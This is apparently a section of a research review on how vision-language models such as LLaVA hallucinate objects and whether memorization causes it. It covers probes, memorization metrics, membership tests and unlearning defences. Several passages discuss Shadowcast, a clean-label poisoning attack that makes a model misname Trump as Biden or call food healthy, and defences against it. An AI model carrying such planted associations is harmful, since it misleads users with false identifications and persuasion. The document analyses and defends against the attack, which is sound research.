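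Three measurements would separate these explanations. Let y_seen be the rate of false "yes" answers on masked training images, y_new the rate on similar masked images that the model has never seen, and y_unrelated the rate when the tester asks about the same objects in pictures that don't suggest them. Then

y_seen = y_unrelated + (y_new − y_unrelated) + (y_seen − y_new)

The first term is the model's tendency to answer "yes", the first bracket is what the surroundings add, and the second bracket is what memory of the particular image adds.

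Ordinary POPE questions give a rough value for the first term. Scores in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) imply that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA wrongly said "yes" for about 5% of randomly chosen absent objects and 7% of common companions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the rates were about 13% and 27%. These rates are far below the roughly 50% that the same sizes of LLaVA-1.5 reached on masked objects, so these models, unlike the original LLaVA, didn't fail simply because they say "yes" to everything.

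Most of the remaining errors must come from the surroundings, the mask or memory. The surroundings are probably a much stronger cue in POPEv2 than in POPE, because the hidden object was in the scene. People may be looking at it or holding it, and its shadow may extend beyond the mask. The mask might also be a cue, since it has the object's approximate size and position, and a black rectangle on a desk looks rather like a screen.

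Filling the gap with a plausible background removes the last of these cues. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this to MSCOCO images to check whether a model could still "detect" a missing object from context. *HII-DPO* (2026) also removed prominent objects, then asked models for detailed descriptions. It calls mentions of the removed objects "scene-conditioned hallucination" and suggests that frequent pairings of scenes and objects in the fine-tuning data may partly explain them. In *ReactBench* (2026), some models that reasoned step by step also reported removed objects based on the scene alone. Inference from the surroundings is therefore a likely explanation for many false reports, although none of these papers compares images inside and outside the training set.

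Testers can also measure the habit of saying "yes" by withholding the picture. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) asked models about the sizes of objects without any image, or with a plain grey one for a model that returned nothing when given only text. This control is useful but incomplete. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses evidence that models answer questions about missing images confidently and often correctly, so a correct answer without a picture can reflect a good guess from the question. A grey image also can't show how much a model infers from the scene around an object, such as a kitchen.

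Only the comparison of seen and unseen masked images isolates the effect of memorization, and it works best if the images are equally difficult. One could split a set of images in half, fine-tune two copies of a model, one on each half, and test both on masked versions of all the images. Each image would be in the fine-tuning data of only one copy, so differences between scenes would cancel out. They may not cancel out when comparing MSCOCO's training and validation sets.

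Li, Zhou and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.5 to write new captions for images in its training data. The original captions contained almost no hallucinated objects, but the new ones contained many. This suggests that memory of individual images is not the main cause of hallucinations, since a model that had memorized the original captions would have repeated their accurate descriptions. It seems more likely that the model had learned which objects tend to appear together and applied this even to images it had seen with correct captions.

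### What the internal states contain

Li, Zhou and colleagues next tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to detect that the object was gone, or detected it and still answered wrongly. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal numbers. Each probe averages the vectors for all the image or text positions at a given layer, then applies a single set of weights to decide whether a dog is present.

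They trained the probes on ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and tested them on 177 images in which they had masked the dog. Probes on the image positions were right 100% of the time in the early stages and 94.92% of the time (9 mistakes) in the last layer. The model's own answers were right 80.79% of the time (34 mistakes).

They conclude that the model correctly represents the object's absence and that the fault lies mainly in the language modelling head, the final layer, which converts an internal vector into a score for each word. Their proposed fix, Obliviate, retrains only this layer.

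The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The head reads only the vector at the last position of the prompt, whereas the 94.92% probe reads an average over the image positions. Information about the dog may be present at the image positions and never reach the last one, in which case even a perfect head would give the wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, the head is itself a linear classifier that chooses "yes" when

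(w_yes − w_no) · h > 0

where h is the last vector and the two w's are the head's weights for the two words. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same h. If that probe were right much more often than the head, the head would be at fault. If it made the same mistakes, the problem would lie in an earlier layer.

The test set is also flawed because every correct answer was "no". A probe that answered "no" to anything unusual, including a black rectangle in a photograph, would get a perfect score. Masking another part of the image and leaving the dog visible would reveal this. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) avoids the problem in its probes of vision encoders by testing on both altered and unaltered versions of each image.

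Dogs were also an easy case, with LLaVA-1.5-7B wrong about 19% of the masked dogs but 51% of all masked objects in POPEv2. The probes therefore provide little evidence about the objects that caused most of the errors. The model may represent the absence of those objects less clearly.

As a second piece of evidence for their conclusion, the researchers recorded the scores that the head gave to absent objects while the model captioned an image of a remote control, a bed and a person. Objects that often appear with a remote control, such as a TV and a laptop, scored higher than unrelated objects. This illustrates co-occurrence bias well, but each score depends on both the head's weights and the vector it receives, so the bias could have entered before the head.

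More recent work on counting suggests that it often does. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images in which the number of something differs from the familiar number. It trained a probe at every layer on the last position of the prompt, which is also the position the head reads. When Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, the probe at some middle layer had assigned the correct number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Later layers then favoured the familiar number, so in these cases the model seems to have overridden the visual evidence before the head was involved. The task and models differ from those in POPEv2, so this doesn't refute Li, Zhou and colleagues' account of LLaVA, but it shows why it matters to probe the right position.

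Probes can overstate or understate what a model knows. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) points out that a probe can use information that the model doesn't use successfully, so an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model knew the answer in any useful sense. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) found concepts for which a model answered correctly at least 93% of the time while the best linear probe reached no more than 67%. Several of these concepts were small parts of a person, such as the hair, and averaging over many positions may have diluted the signal.

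### Encoder, connector or language model

Jing and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about where the errors arise. They gave the language model from LLaVA a written list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture, then asked it the POPE questions.

| Model and input | Random absent objects | Frequent absent objects | Common companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, image | 87.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
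| Its language model, object list | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Same language model before LLaVA's training, object list | 92.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

(The figures are accuracy on questions about present and absent objects together.) From these results they infer that the language model is reliable when it has correct information, so hallucinations must come mainly from the vision encoder or the connector. But finding the word "dog" in a short list is much easier than interpreting several hundred visual tokens. The result rules out a language model that says "yes" regardless of its input, but not one that falls back on common objects when the visual evidence is unclear. The advantage of text was also less consistent on harder questions. On questions about relations between objects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.2% with a written description and 67.6% with the image.

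In a test of the encoder, CLIP chose between a sentence naming an object in the image and one naming an absent object. It was right 83–87% of the time, so it makes some mistakes by itself. However, this test uses CLIP's summary of the whole image, while LLaVA receives separate features for each part of it. That may be why the larger LLaVA scored 91.3% on the version where CLIP scored 83.3%.

Jing and colleagues' evidence on the connector is mixed. Probes trained to classify images lost at most 1.6% of their accuracy after the features passed through it, so it preserves most of the information. But the converted features had cosine similarities of only 0.03–0.06 with the vectors for the words in matching captions, where 1 means the same direction. They suggest that this poor alignment causes hallucinations. However, LLaVA answers most questions correctly using these features, so a language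 model can evidently learn to use vectors that don't resemble word vectors.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, blame the encoder more directly. They argue that CLIP's own training data contain some objects far more often than others, so the encoder produces traces of common objects whatever the input. As evidence, they replaced the images in POPE with random noise and found that LLaVA-1.5 often reported cars, chairs and tables.

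But those answers came from the whole model, and a language model with a raised prior for chairs would give the same answers even if the encoder's output contained no information about a chair. The counts may also be inflated for common objects. Half of POPE's questions are about objects present in the original photographs, so it asks about chairs more often than giraffes, and every "yes" is an error when the image is noise. Error rates per question would be more informative than totals.

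SHIELD (Huang et al., ICLR 2026) provides somewhat better evidence. One of its steps passes 32 noise images through the encoder and subtracts their average features from those of the real image. Adding this step to its other corrections reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 40.4% to 36.6%. Correcting the encoder's output therefore helps, but it could do so by compensating for a bias later in the model.

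Changing either the visual evidence or the language model's bias can correct a hallucination. Suppose the model says "yes" when e + b is above zero, where e is the visual evidence for the object and b is the language model's bias towards reporting it. If e is −1 and b is +2 for a masked laptop, the model wrongly says "yes". Clearer features that lower e to −3 would correct the answer, and so would retraining that lowers b to 0.5. A written list without a laptop might lower e to −10, and the bias would then be too small to change the answer. Jing and colleagues' lists, SHIELD's subtraction and a retrained head could therefore all reduce hallucinations in the same model, but their success wouldn't show whether the evidence was unusually weak or the bias unusually strong.

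The findings are therefore mostly compatible, but the strongest claims made for them conflict. Jing and colleagues and Li, Zhou and colleagues both studied LLaVA's answers about whether objects are present, and the main fault behind the same errors can't be both before the language model and in its last layer. The studies probably emphasize different errors. CLIP's mistakes matter most when an object is small or hard to distinguish from another, while in the masked-dog errors the necessary information was apparently available but the model didn't use it.

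The dispute matters less for concepts learned during fine-tuning when the encoder is frozen, as in LLaVA. Huang and colleagues attribute the encoder's bias to its pretraining, so that bias alone can't explain errors that begin only with fine-tuning.

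## Direct measurements of what these models memorize

Testing whether memorization causes hallucinations requires measuring memorization separately from hallucinations, and several groups have developed ways to do this for vision-language models. Most of them were concerned with leaks of private or copyrighted data, so they had little reason to check whether the same models misdescribed new images.

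### Training with and without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues formalized the idea in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For a training example x,

mem(x) = average of M(f, x) over models trained with x − average of M(f, x) over models trained without x

where f is a trained model and M is its performance on x, such as the share of words it predicts correctly from the words before them.

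An example's memorization score is how much better models predict it when they were trained on it than when they were not. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes eight models on random halves of a dataset, and four of the halves contain a captioned photograph of Joe Biden. If those four models predict 90% of the caption's words on average and the other four predict 60%, the score is 30 percentage points. The 60% reflects what a model can work out from the picture, grammar and other captions. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), which restates this definition, counts an example as memorized only if the difference is large.

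Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. They needed so many because training is partly random, so the difference between any two models would have been mostly noise. Memorization increased with the number of passes through the data.

Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the data, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39). The score's definition explains why this differs from the usual finding that models memorize repeated text more strongly. If an article has ten near-duplicates, about 94% of the models that did not train on the article itself trained on at least one near-duplicate, and can predict the article nearly as well as models that trained on the article.

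An overrepresented concept has the same problem. Suppose the dataset above contains 49 other photographs of Biden with similar captions. A model trained without one photograph still trains on about 25 of the others and might predict 86% of the missing caption, so the score would fall from 30 points to 4. The model may have memorized Biden thoroughly, but no single photograph is responsible. To measure memorization of the concept, the researcher has to leave out all 50 photographs at once. The models trained without them can also serve as the controls for counting false reports of Biden.

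Zhang and colleagues also measured influence, which is how much training on one example changes a model's performance on another. If training on a photograph of Biden led a model to misidentify Donald Trump, the photograph would have a negative influence on the correct caption for Trump's picture. In their text data, an example usually had to be memorized to have much influence on another, but influence dropped among the most strongly memorized examples. Many of these were oddly formatted or otherwise low-quality texts with little relevance to other examples. A strongly memorized example therefore may not affect a model's other answers.

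### Recovering objects that a caption leaves out

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the comparison to models like CLIP. These models convert images and captions into vectors, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. Because the models don't generate text, the test has to use the vectors to detect memorization.

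Jayaraman and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of image-caption pairs. They took a caption from the first model's training data and had each model find the images closest to it in a third, public collection. An object detector then listed the objects in those images. If the caption mentions only a dog but the training photograph also shows a bicycle and a bench, a model that memorized the pair should tend to retrieve images with bicycles and benches. The second model's results show how many of these objects to expect from general correlations, such as dogs and benches often appearing together in parks.

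For each model, they calculated

precision = objects shared with the training image / all objects in the retrieved images

recall = objects shared with the training image / all objects in the training image

and used the gaps between the two models as the measure of memorization. For example, if the training photograph has five objects and the retrieved images include four of them for the first model and two for the second, the recall gap is 40 points. Errors by the detector should largely cancel out because it processes both models' results.

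Jayaraman and colleagues found significant memorization in models trained on as many as 50 million pairs, including models that performed well on new data. Of the training changes they tried, randomly masking words in the captions worked best. It reduced memorization considerably but lowered performance moderately. *Captured by Captions* (2025), which measures memorization from the model's vectors instead of from retrieved objects, did not find this trade-off. It also notes that a test based on objects misses other things a model could memorize, such as how the objects are arranged.

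Training two large models for every test takes a lot of compute. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (2025), Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues estimated the general correlations without retraining, so they could test published models. The published models typically memorized less than similar models trained on only part of the data. Experiments on smaller training sets may therefore overstate how much a widely used encoder memorizes, though fine-tuning sets are smaller still.

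The déjà vu test provides good evidence that training on images and captions leaves specific memories, but it tests something very different from targeted hallucination. It uses a training photograph's own caption to recover objects that were in that photograph, whereas a hallucinating model would report those objects in a different photograph that doesn't contain them. The test also depends on both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder. LLaVA uses only the image encoder, so some of the measured memory may be in the text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't have.

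### Names learned from photographs or descriptions

*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies a model that does write answers. The researchers invented 100 people, each with a unique name, and generated 100 photographs and 100 descriptions of each person for training, plus one of each for testing. Because the people don't exist, the model can't have learned their names earlier, so a separate control model is less necessary.

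Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned with LoRA to name people from either photographs or descriptions, then tested on both. The table shows results from models that also learned each person's favourite number. Its ranges cover three ways of teaching the number.

| Learned names from | Correct name, new description | Correct name, new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Photographs | 62–68% | 100% |

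The model could evidently use what it learned in one form to answer questions in the other, but with substantial loss. The loss was smaller from photographs to descriptions than from descriptions to photographs. The larger 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma did better in both forms but did not transfer a noticeably larger share of what they had learned.

The model may have gotten some answers right without having memorized the individual person. The researchers chose names to suit each person's gender and one of eight demographic groups. If the 100 people were spread evenly, each combination of gender and group would contain about six people, and a model that had learned only which names belonged to which combination would be right about 16% of the time. The 35% is well above that, but the difference between the two is a better estimate of how much the model recalled about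 individuals than the 35% alone.

When the model trained on the same photograph of each person in every epoch, its accuracy on new photographs began to fall after 25 epochs. When it trained on a different photograph of each person in each epoch, accuracy rose to a high level without that early decline. Each name appeared equally often in both cases, so variety seems to have helped the model link the name to the person rather than to one picture. Ordinary fine-tuning data usually resemble the second case, with many different images of an overrepresented concept.

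Wen and colleagues also tried to replace the names a model had learned by training it to give the same people different ones. If the retraining used the same form as the original training, photographs or descriptions, the replacement worked about equally well in both forms. When they instead retrained a photograph-trained model on descriptions, it became much less able to give the old names from descriptions but only slightly less able to give them from photographs. A concept can therefore seem forgotten in text and still be recalled from a picture.

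The model reached 100% in the form it trained on, whether photographs or text, so these results don't directly test Ho and colleagues' claim that multimodal data makes memorization worse. *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It tested systems that look up sources before answering and counted how often they answered correctly when the lookup had failed. Fine-tuned models relied more on memorization and were also more accurate, at 72% compared with 52%. Models drew on knowledge stored in their weights 15–25% more often for questions about images than about text. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' claim, but the image and text questions were different, and a correct answer without a source may come from pretraining.

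In Wen and colleagues' study, a model trained on descriptions failed to name about 65% of the people in new photographs. It may have given them other names from the training data, which would be targeted hallucinations, or names it had never trained on. Separating these errors would have provided useful evidence on hallucination, but the study reports only accuracy. It also does not test photographs of strangers.

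### Private details unrelated to the task

Models may also retain details that don't help answer the training questions. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) printed invented user names and ID numbers on images used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The questions were about the rest of the image, such as whether a child was wearing a helmet, and could be answered without reading the user name in the corner.

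After fine-tuning, Ju and colleagues printed only user names on new images. Half the images carried one of five names the model had seen in training, and half carried one of five it had not. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's internal vectors to distinguish the two groups. For Qwen-VL fine-tuned on one dataset, the last-layer probe's accuracy was 85.5% before fine-tuning and 91.3% after fine-tuning with names on half the training images. Putting names on every training image raised it only to 92.2%.

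The starting point is high because the same ten names appear in the probe's training and test data. The probe can therefore learn which five belong to each group from the names themselves, even if the model has never seen them. Only the gain of about six points could be due to memory, and part of that gain may come from fine-tuning in general, because the baseline is the model before any fine-tuning rather than one fine-tuned on the same images without names.

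Ju and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a second test, in which they asked for the ID number belonging to the name. The probe's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 90.0%, and they infer that the model had linked each name to its number. But the probe only had to identify the group the name came from, which it could mostly do before the model had seen any numbers. When asked directly for the ID number, the fine-tuned model was never right, so if the probe detected memory, that memory had no effect on the answer.

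Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught a model people's names using photographs with the person's favourite number printed on them. They later compared the model's prediction error on photographs showing the correct number with its error on photographs showing someone else's. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one, so 50% is chance. The AUC rose from about 50% to around 70% after 100 epochs, but attempts to make the model state the numbers almost always failed.

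Ju and colleagues attribute their result to small training batches. Across the whole dataset, the printed names have nothing to do with the answers, but in a small batch they may happen to coincide, and the model updates its weights on that coincidence. For two unrelated quantities, the correlation in a batch of m examples typically differs from zero by about

1 / √(m − 1)

which is 0.38 for a batch of 8 and 0.09 for a batch of 128. To test this, they calculated the weight update for the same batch with and without the printed names and compared the directions, with 100 meaning identical. On images from COCO, the similarity for Qwen-VL was 92.0 with one image per batch, 95.2 with four and 96.7 with eight. The other four datasets showed the same trend.

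This is consistent with their explanation, but averaging over more images would bring the two updates closer together whenever the printed names affect each image differently. The comparison also covers only single updates, not how much a model has memorized after training with different batch sizes. To test that, one could fine-tune a separate model for each batch size and run the same probes on all of them.

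Bigger batches would probably do little against an overrepresented concept. Averaging over more examples cancels coincidental patterns, but the link between pictures of Biden and his name remains because it is a real pattern in the data. Shadowcast worked with batches of 128.

The same experiments suggest that wording affects what a model learns in one step more than pixels do. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, similarity was 92.9 after printing names on the images, 85.3 after rotating, flipping or recolouring them, and 5.3 after GPT-4 rephrased the text. This is unsurprising because training directly rewards the words of the answer, but it is a reason to take stock phrases in planted captions seriously.

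### Testing whether an image was in the training data

Membership tests try to tell whether a model was trained on a particular example, usually from how confidently it responds. If they worked reliably on vision-language models, they would measure memorization with little compute, because they don't require training extra models. Reported AUCs for earlier tests on LLaVA were above 80%.

*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmarks behind such results were flawed. In one of them, the training images came from a collection gathered before 2014, while the unseen images had been posted online after 2024. A small image classifier with no access to any vision-language model separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.1%. The best membership test on LLaVA-1.5 reached 66.6%. The tests also separated two groups of images that were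 both in the training data, with an AUC of up to 84.8% for LLaVA-1.5, because the groups came from different sources.

When Zhu, Li and colleagues drew seen and unseen images at random from the same source, existing tests were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. One reason they give is that developers typically train on huge datasets for one epoch, so a single image leaves little trace. Another is that the tester often doesn't have the caption used in training. The model's confidence also varies a lot from image to image for reasons unrelated to training.

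They found that membership tests become feasible when the model has been fine-tuned for several epochs, when the tester has the original text, or when the tester combines evidence from a set of images. The first condition supports the assumption that fine-tuning leaves stronger traces than pretraining. However, Shadowcast trained LLaVA-1.5 for only one epoch, so a membership test on one of its planted photographs might fail even though the model had learned to misidentify Trump.

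Combining images is more relevant to memorized concepts. If scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the AUC for an average of n images is

Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one image))

where Φ converts a distance from the mean, in standard deviations, into a probability. A test with an AUC of 53% on single photographs would reach about 70% on sets of 50. Photographs of one person aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. And a positive result would only establish that the model trained on the photographs, not that it had become more likely to name the person elsewhere.

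### Two results from text models

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate eventually led to what they call over-memorization. They detected it by a rise in perplexity, which increases as the model assigns lower probability to the test solutions. They suggest that the model concentrates probability on the solutions it trained on, leaving little for other valid ones.

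One study compared the same LLaMA-3.1-8B run after 3 and 10 epochs. Accuracy on the main test set was 75.6% after 3 epochs and 76.4% after 10, although perplexity was about 4.5 times as high after 10. But average accuracy on other test sets fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Adding a harmless opening sentence to the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points for the 3-epoch model and 4.0 points for the 10-epoch model.

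This supports one part of Ho and colleagues' account, that a model can do well on a standard benchmark after memorizing too much. It doesn't support the rest, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily repeat anything from the training data. The differences were also fairly small, and the researchers did not count how often errors resembled memorized solutions.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, directly measured models' memory of false statements. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several chains of reasoning for a question and training makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. A chain can contain a false claim and still reach the right answer, and training then reinforces the claim too. About 27% to 55% of the sentences in their models' reasoning contained a false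 claim.

For a false claim h, they defined

m(h) = average recall of h after the update that reinforced it − recall of h just before

Recall was measured using a multiple-choice question with the false claim and three other options. If a model chose the false claim for 30 of 100 questions before the updates and 35 afterwards, its score would be 5 points. The average across six models and two datasets was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false claims the models had made about questions outside the training set. The claims' probability in ordinary text also rose sharply after the update and stayed higher.

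Whether the model had retracted the claim later in the same chain made almost no difference. When offered "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training. A penalty for drifting from the original model lowered memorization by only about half a point. Memorization was strongest for the hardest questions, perhaps because the training method gives extra weight to the few correct chains.

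The comparison with untrained questions rules out a general change in how confidently the models answered, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training on the topic itself. False claims from unrewarded answers to the same training questions would be a closer control. Atmakuru and Goyal also caution that choosing a false claim from a list doesn't mean the model would produce it on its own.

Their mechanism also differs from the one proposed for vision-language models. In their case, the training data contain the falsehood, and the model repeats it when given the question it came from. In the vision-language case, a clean-label photograph of Biden has a true caption, and the model errs by applying that caption to someone else.

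### Memorization and false reports in the same model

None of these vision-language studies pairs a memorization score with a separate rate of false reports from the same model. Jayaraman and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Zhu, Li and colleagues show that memorization occurs, or under what conditions a test can detect it. Ju and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. POPEv2 counts false reports on images from the training data but doesn't measure memorization independently. Atmakuru and Goyal come closer, but their memorization score is itself the recall of false claims, so it can't show that memorization causes false reports.

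Sun and colleagues' comparison of memorization and priming comes closest to the required measurement. The two rose together in only one of the three model families they tested, so even in text the link depends on the model.

Invented people like those Wen and colleagues used would also work well in a test with images. A researcher could fine-tune some models on one repeated photograph of each person and others on varied photographs, with the same number of exposures to each name. The researcher would then measure how well each model recalls the names, show it generated photographs of strangers, and count how often it gives them a name from the training data. A third group of models, trained on the same photographs without names, would show how often those names come up anyway. If models with better recall misnamed strangers more often, that would be evidence for memorization as the cause.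 If the first two groups misnamed strangers equally often despite a clear difference in recall, the frequency of the names in training would be the better explanation.

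## Defences as tests of the explanation

Because a defence against targeted hallucinations changes the data, the training or the model, it can also test what causes them. If memorization of a concept causes the false reports, weakening that memorization should reduce them, while cleaning the pixels of the training images should not. If Shadowcast instead works by linking features of Trump's face to Biden's name, a thorough enough cleaning should stop it. Ho and colleagues report that purifying the images has not worked, but that their own defence, RejectShield, which targets memorization, has worked.

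### RejectShield and purification

Ho and colleagues call RejectShield "a simple rejection-based defense that explicitly disrupts memorization." They report that it reduces attack success by up to 99% while largely preserving normal performance. They tested it in eight settings, which vary the version of the attack, its goal, the family of models and the attacker's access to the victim. The eight settings can't cover every combination, since even two options for each factor would make 16. The 99% is the best result; if it is a relative reduction, it would lower a success rate of 95% to about 1%. According to the project page, success rates consistently fall to near zero, which suggests that the reductions in the other settings were nearly as large. The page gives no figure for any loss of normal performance.

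The page also doesn't explain what the defence rejects, and the defence's name fits two quite different designs. The defender might discard suspicious examples before training. That would reveal little about the cause, because removing the planted pairs stops the attack under either explanation. Or the defender might add training examples whose answers reject the concept, such as a photograph of another politician with the answer "This is not Joe Biden."

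Even the added rejection examples would probably work under both explanations, because they change the model's answer, and the explanations differ only in how the model arrives at it. If the model has memorized Biden and names him too readily, the examples train it to be more selective. If the pixel changes have linked Trump's features to Biden's name, rejection examples with similar features weaken that link, as correctly captioned photographs of Trump would.

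Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much each result should count. Suppose that someone considers the two explanations equally likely beforehand. After a result, the probability of memorization is

P(result | memorization) / [P(result | memorization) + P(result | false link)]

The table applies this to some invented but plausible chances.

| Result | Chance under memorization | Chance under a false link | Probability of memorization afterwards |
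|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection examples stop the errors | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Purification fails | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Purification restores the original features and still fails | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, RejectShield's success is very weak evidence for memorization, however large the reduction. The failure of purification is slightly stronger evidence. The result in the last row would be nearly conclusive, and researchers could check for it with the feature comparison described earlier.

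Changing an image's pixels can correct an error that altered pixels did not cause. *Poison as Cure* describes adding specially optimized noise to images to reduce ordinary object hallucinations in unpoisoned models, without changing their weights. Huang and colleagues also list the encoder's sensitivity to minor perturbations among the causes of hallucination. So although JPEG compression stopped Shadowcast on one of its four tasks, that result alone doesn't prove that the compression removed the attacker's perturbation.

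### A more informative rejection experiment

The experiment could be more decisive if the rejection images showed only men whose features the encoder places far from Trump's, each paired with the answer that the man is not Biden. If the model calls Trump Biden because it has memorized Biden too broadly, learning that these men are not Biden should also make that error less likely. If the error comes from a specific link between Trump's features and Biden's name, it should mostly remain.

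Two control models would make the results easier to interpret. One would be trained on the same number of ordinary captioned images, because any additional clean data dilute the planted pairs, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on clean data afterwards erased a planted behaviour. The other would be trained on rejection examples about an unrelated person. If those also stopped the errors, the model would have become less likely to name anyone, rather than having forgotten Biden.

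The researcher would also have to measure memorization before and after the defence. If the false reports disappear but the model completes the planted captions as well as before, the defence has suppressed an answer without disrupting the memory. False reports that persist after the model gets worse at completing the captions would be evidence against memorization as the main cause.

The effect of a defence on normal performance needs an equally specific test. A model that refused to identify Biden in photographs of him would fail completely for a user who had fine-tuned it to recognize him, yet it would lose almost nothing on a benchmark of everyday scenes.

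### Whether the defender must know the concept

To write rejection examples that name Biden, the defender must already suspect that the attack involves him. This might not be hard with a general set of 3,500 captioned images, because counting the names in the captions would show that one politician appears about 50 times. The persuasion attacks would be harder to notice, because food is a common subject and a few dozen captions that describe meals as healthy would not look strange.

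A defender could teach the model to refuse a whole category of request, such as identifying people. This would block the Trump-to-Biden attack without anyone having to guess the name, but it would also remove correct identifications, and it wouldn't help with a question about whether a hamburger is healthy. A defence that covers both kinds of attack must either find the overrepresented concepts automatically or make the model more cautious in general. These approaches would have different drawbacks, and general caution would be a weaker test of the explanation because a more cautious model makes fewer errors of every kind.

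Defence is easier when the fine-tuning is not malicious. A company that trains a model on its own products knows which concept it has overrepresented, as does a user who personalizes a model with negative examples.

### Obliviate: unlearning the model's own errors

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Li, Zhou and colleagues used Obliviate, the unlearning method they based on their probes of LLaVA-1.5, to reduce object hallucinations. They treat any disagreement between the model's output and a training image's reference caption as a sign of a bias acquired in training.

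The method first has the model write new captions for images from its training data. Software compares the objects in each new caption with those in the reference caption and extracts the phrase around each hallucinated object. If the model writes "A woman sits on a bed, and there is a laptop beside her" and there is no laptop, the phrase to unlearn is "and there is a laptop beside her". The lead-in words matter because they make the model likely to name an object next. The correct part of the sentence stays out of the unlearning data, and if an object appears several times, the software keeps only the first mention.

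Training then minimizes

− Σ log p(reference answers) + α · Σ log p(hallucinated phrases)

where α sets the strength of the unlearning. The first term is the usual training objective. The second reverses it, so that training lowers the probability of the phrases; researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the usual error on those words. The second term has no lower limit, since log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Without the first term, the model could go on reducing the total by damaging its language in general.

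Obliviate updates only the language modelling head, the model's final layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the model. For the LLaVA-1.5 models, Li, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 captions with hallucinations and 36,000 other examples for the first term. For LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, they used 2,000 such captions and 8,000 other examples. The models ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Li, Zhou and colleagues report significantly fewer hallucinations in both answers to yes-or-no questions and free descriptions, and results comparable to or better than those of preference training with far less computation. The method also reduced some errors that don't concern objects.

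This is good evidence that developers can correct many hallucinations in the last layer. It is weaker evidence that the errors come from training on particular concepts, because Obliviate penalizes every hallucinated object, however common it was in the data. A model that had only become less willing to mention objects it was unsure about would also hallucinate less. To test for an effect on one concept, a researcher could fine-tune a model on data with too many umbrellas and then unlearn only phrases about other objects. If false reports of umbrellas fell just as much as when the umbrella phrases were included, Obliviate would be working mainly by making the model more cautious in general.

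Obliviate would probably miss Shadowcast. It finds errors by comparing the model's captions with the reference captions, but when a poisoned model captions a planted photograph as Biden, its caption matches the reference. The error appears only on photographs of Trump, and the training data may contain none. Obliviate is more likely to catch errors caused by accidental overrepresentation, because the fine-tuning set usually includes some pictures that lack the overrepresented concept, and the model can wrongly mention it when captioning them.

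### Whether unlearning removes a memory

Unlearning can stop a model from giving a hallucinated answer while leaving most of what produced it in the model. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) tested this with EFUF, an earlier method for unlearning hallucinations in vision-language models. After unlearning, the models wrote captions without hallucinations. The researchers then retrained them on a small amount of the data that had originally led to hallucinations. The errors came back after only tens of examples, and with more examples the hallucination rate returned to its original level. The paper proposes SARE, a method meant to make the removal more lasting.

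The same procedure would be a useful test of RejectShield. Suppose 30 planted pairs were enough to make the original model misidentify Trump as Biden in 60% of photographs. If a defended model reached the same rate after five pairs, most of what it had learned must have survived the defence. If it needed about 30 again, the defence had probably erased it. The test wouldn't identify what survived, since either a memorized concept or a false link between features and a name could speed up relearning.

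Researchers have also used hallucinations to search for memorized content in text models. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares a model's output with trusted evidence, marks the unsupported passages, traces them to a small set of internal pathways and edits those pathways. According to the paper, some unsupported statements come from missing knowledge or failed retrieval and may need correction instead of removal, and choosing which accurate content to remove requires outside information, such as a policy or a record of its source. This requirement matters for both clean-label attacks and honest narrow data, because "This is Joe Biden" is true of every picture the model learned it from.

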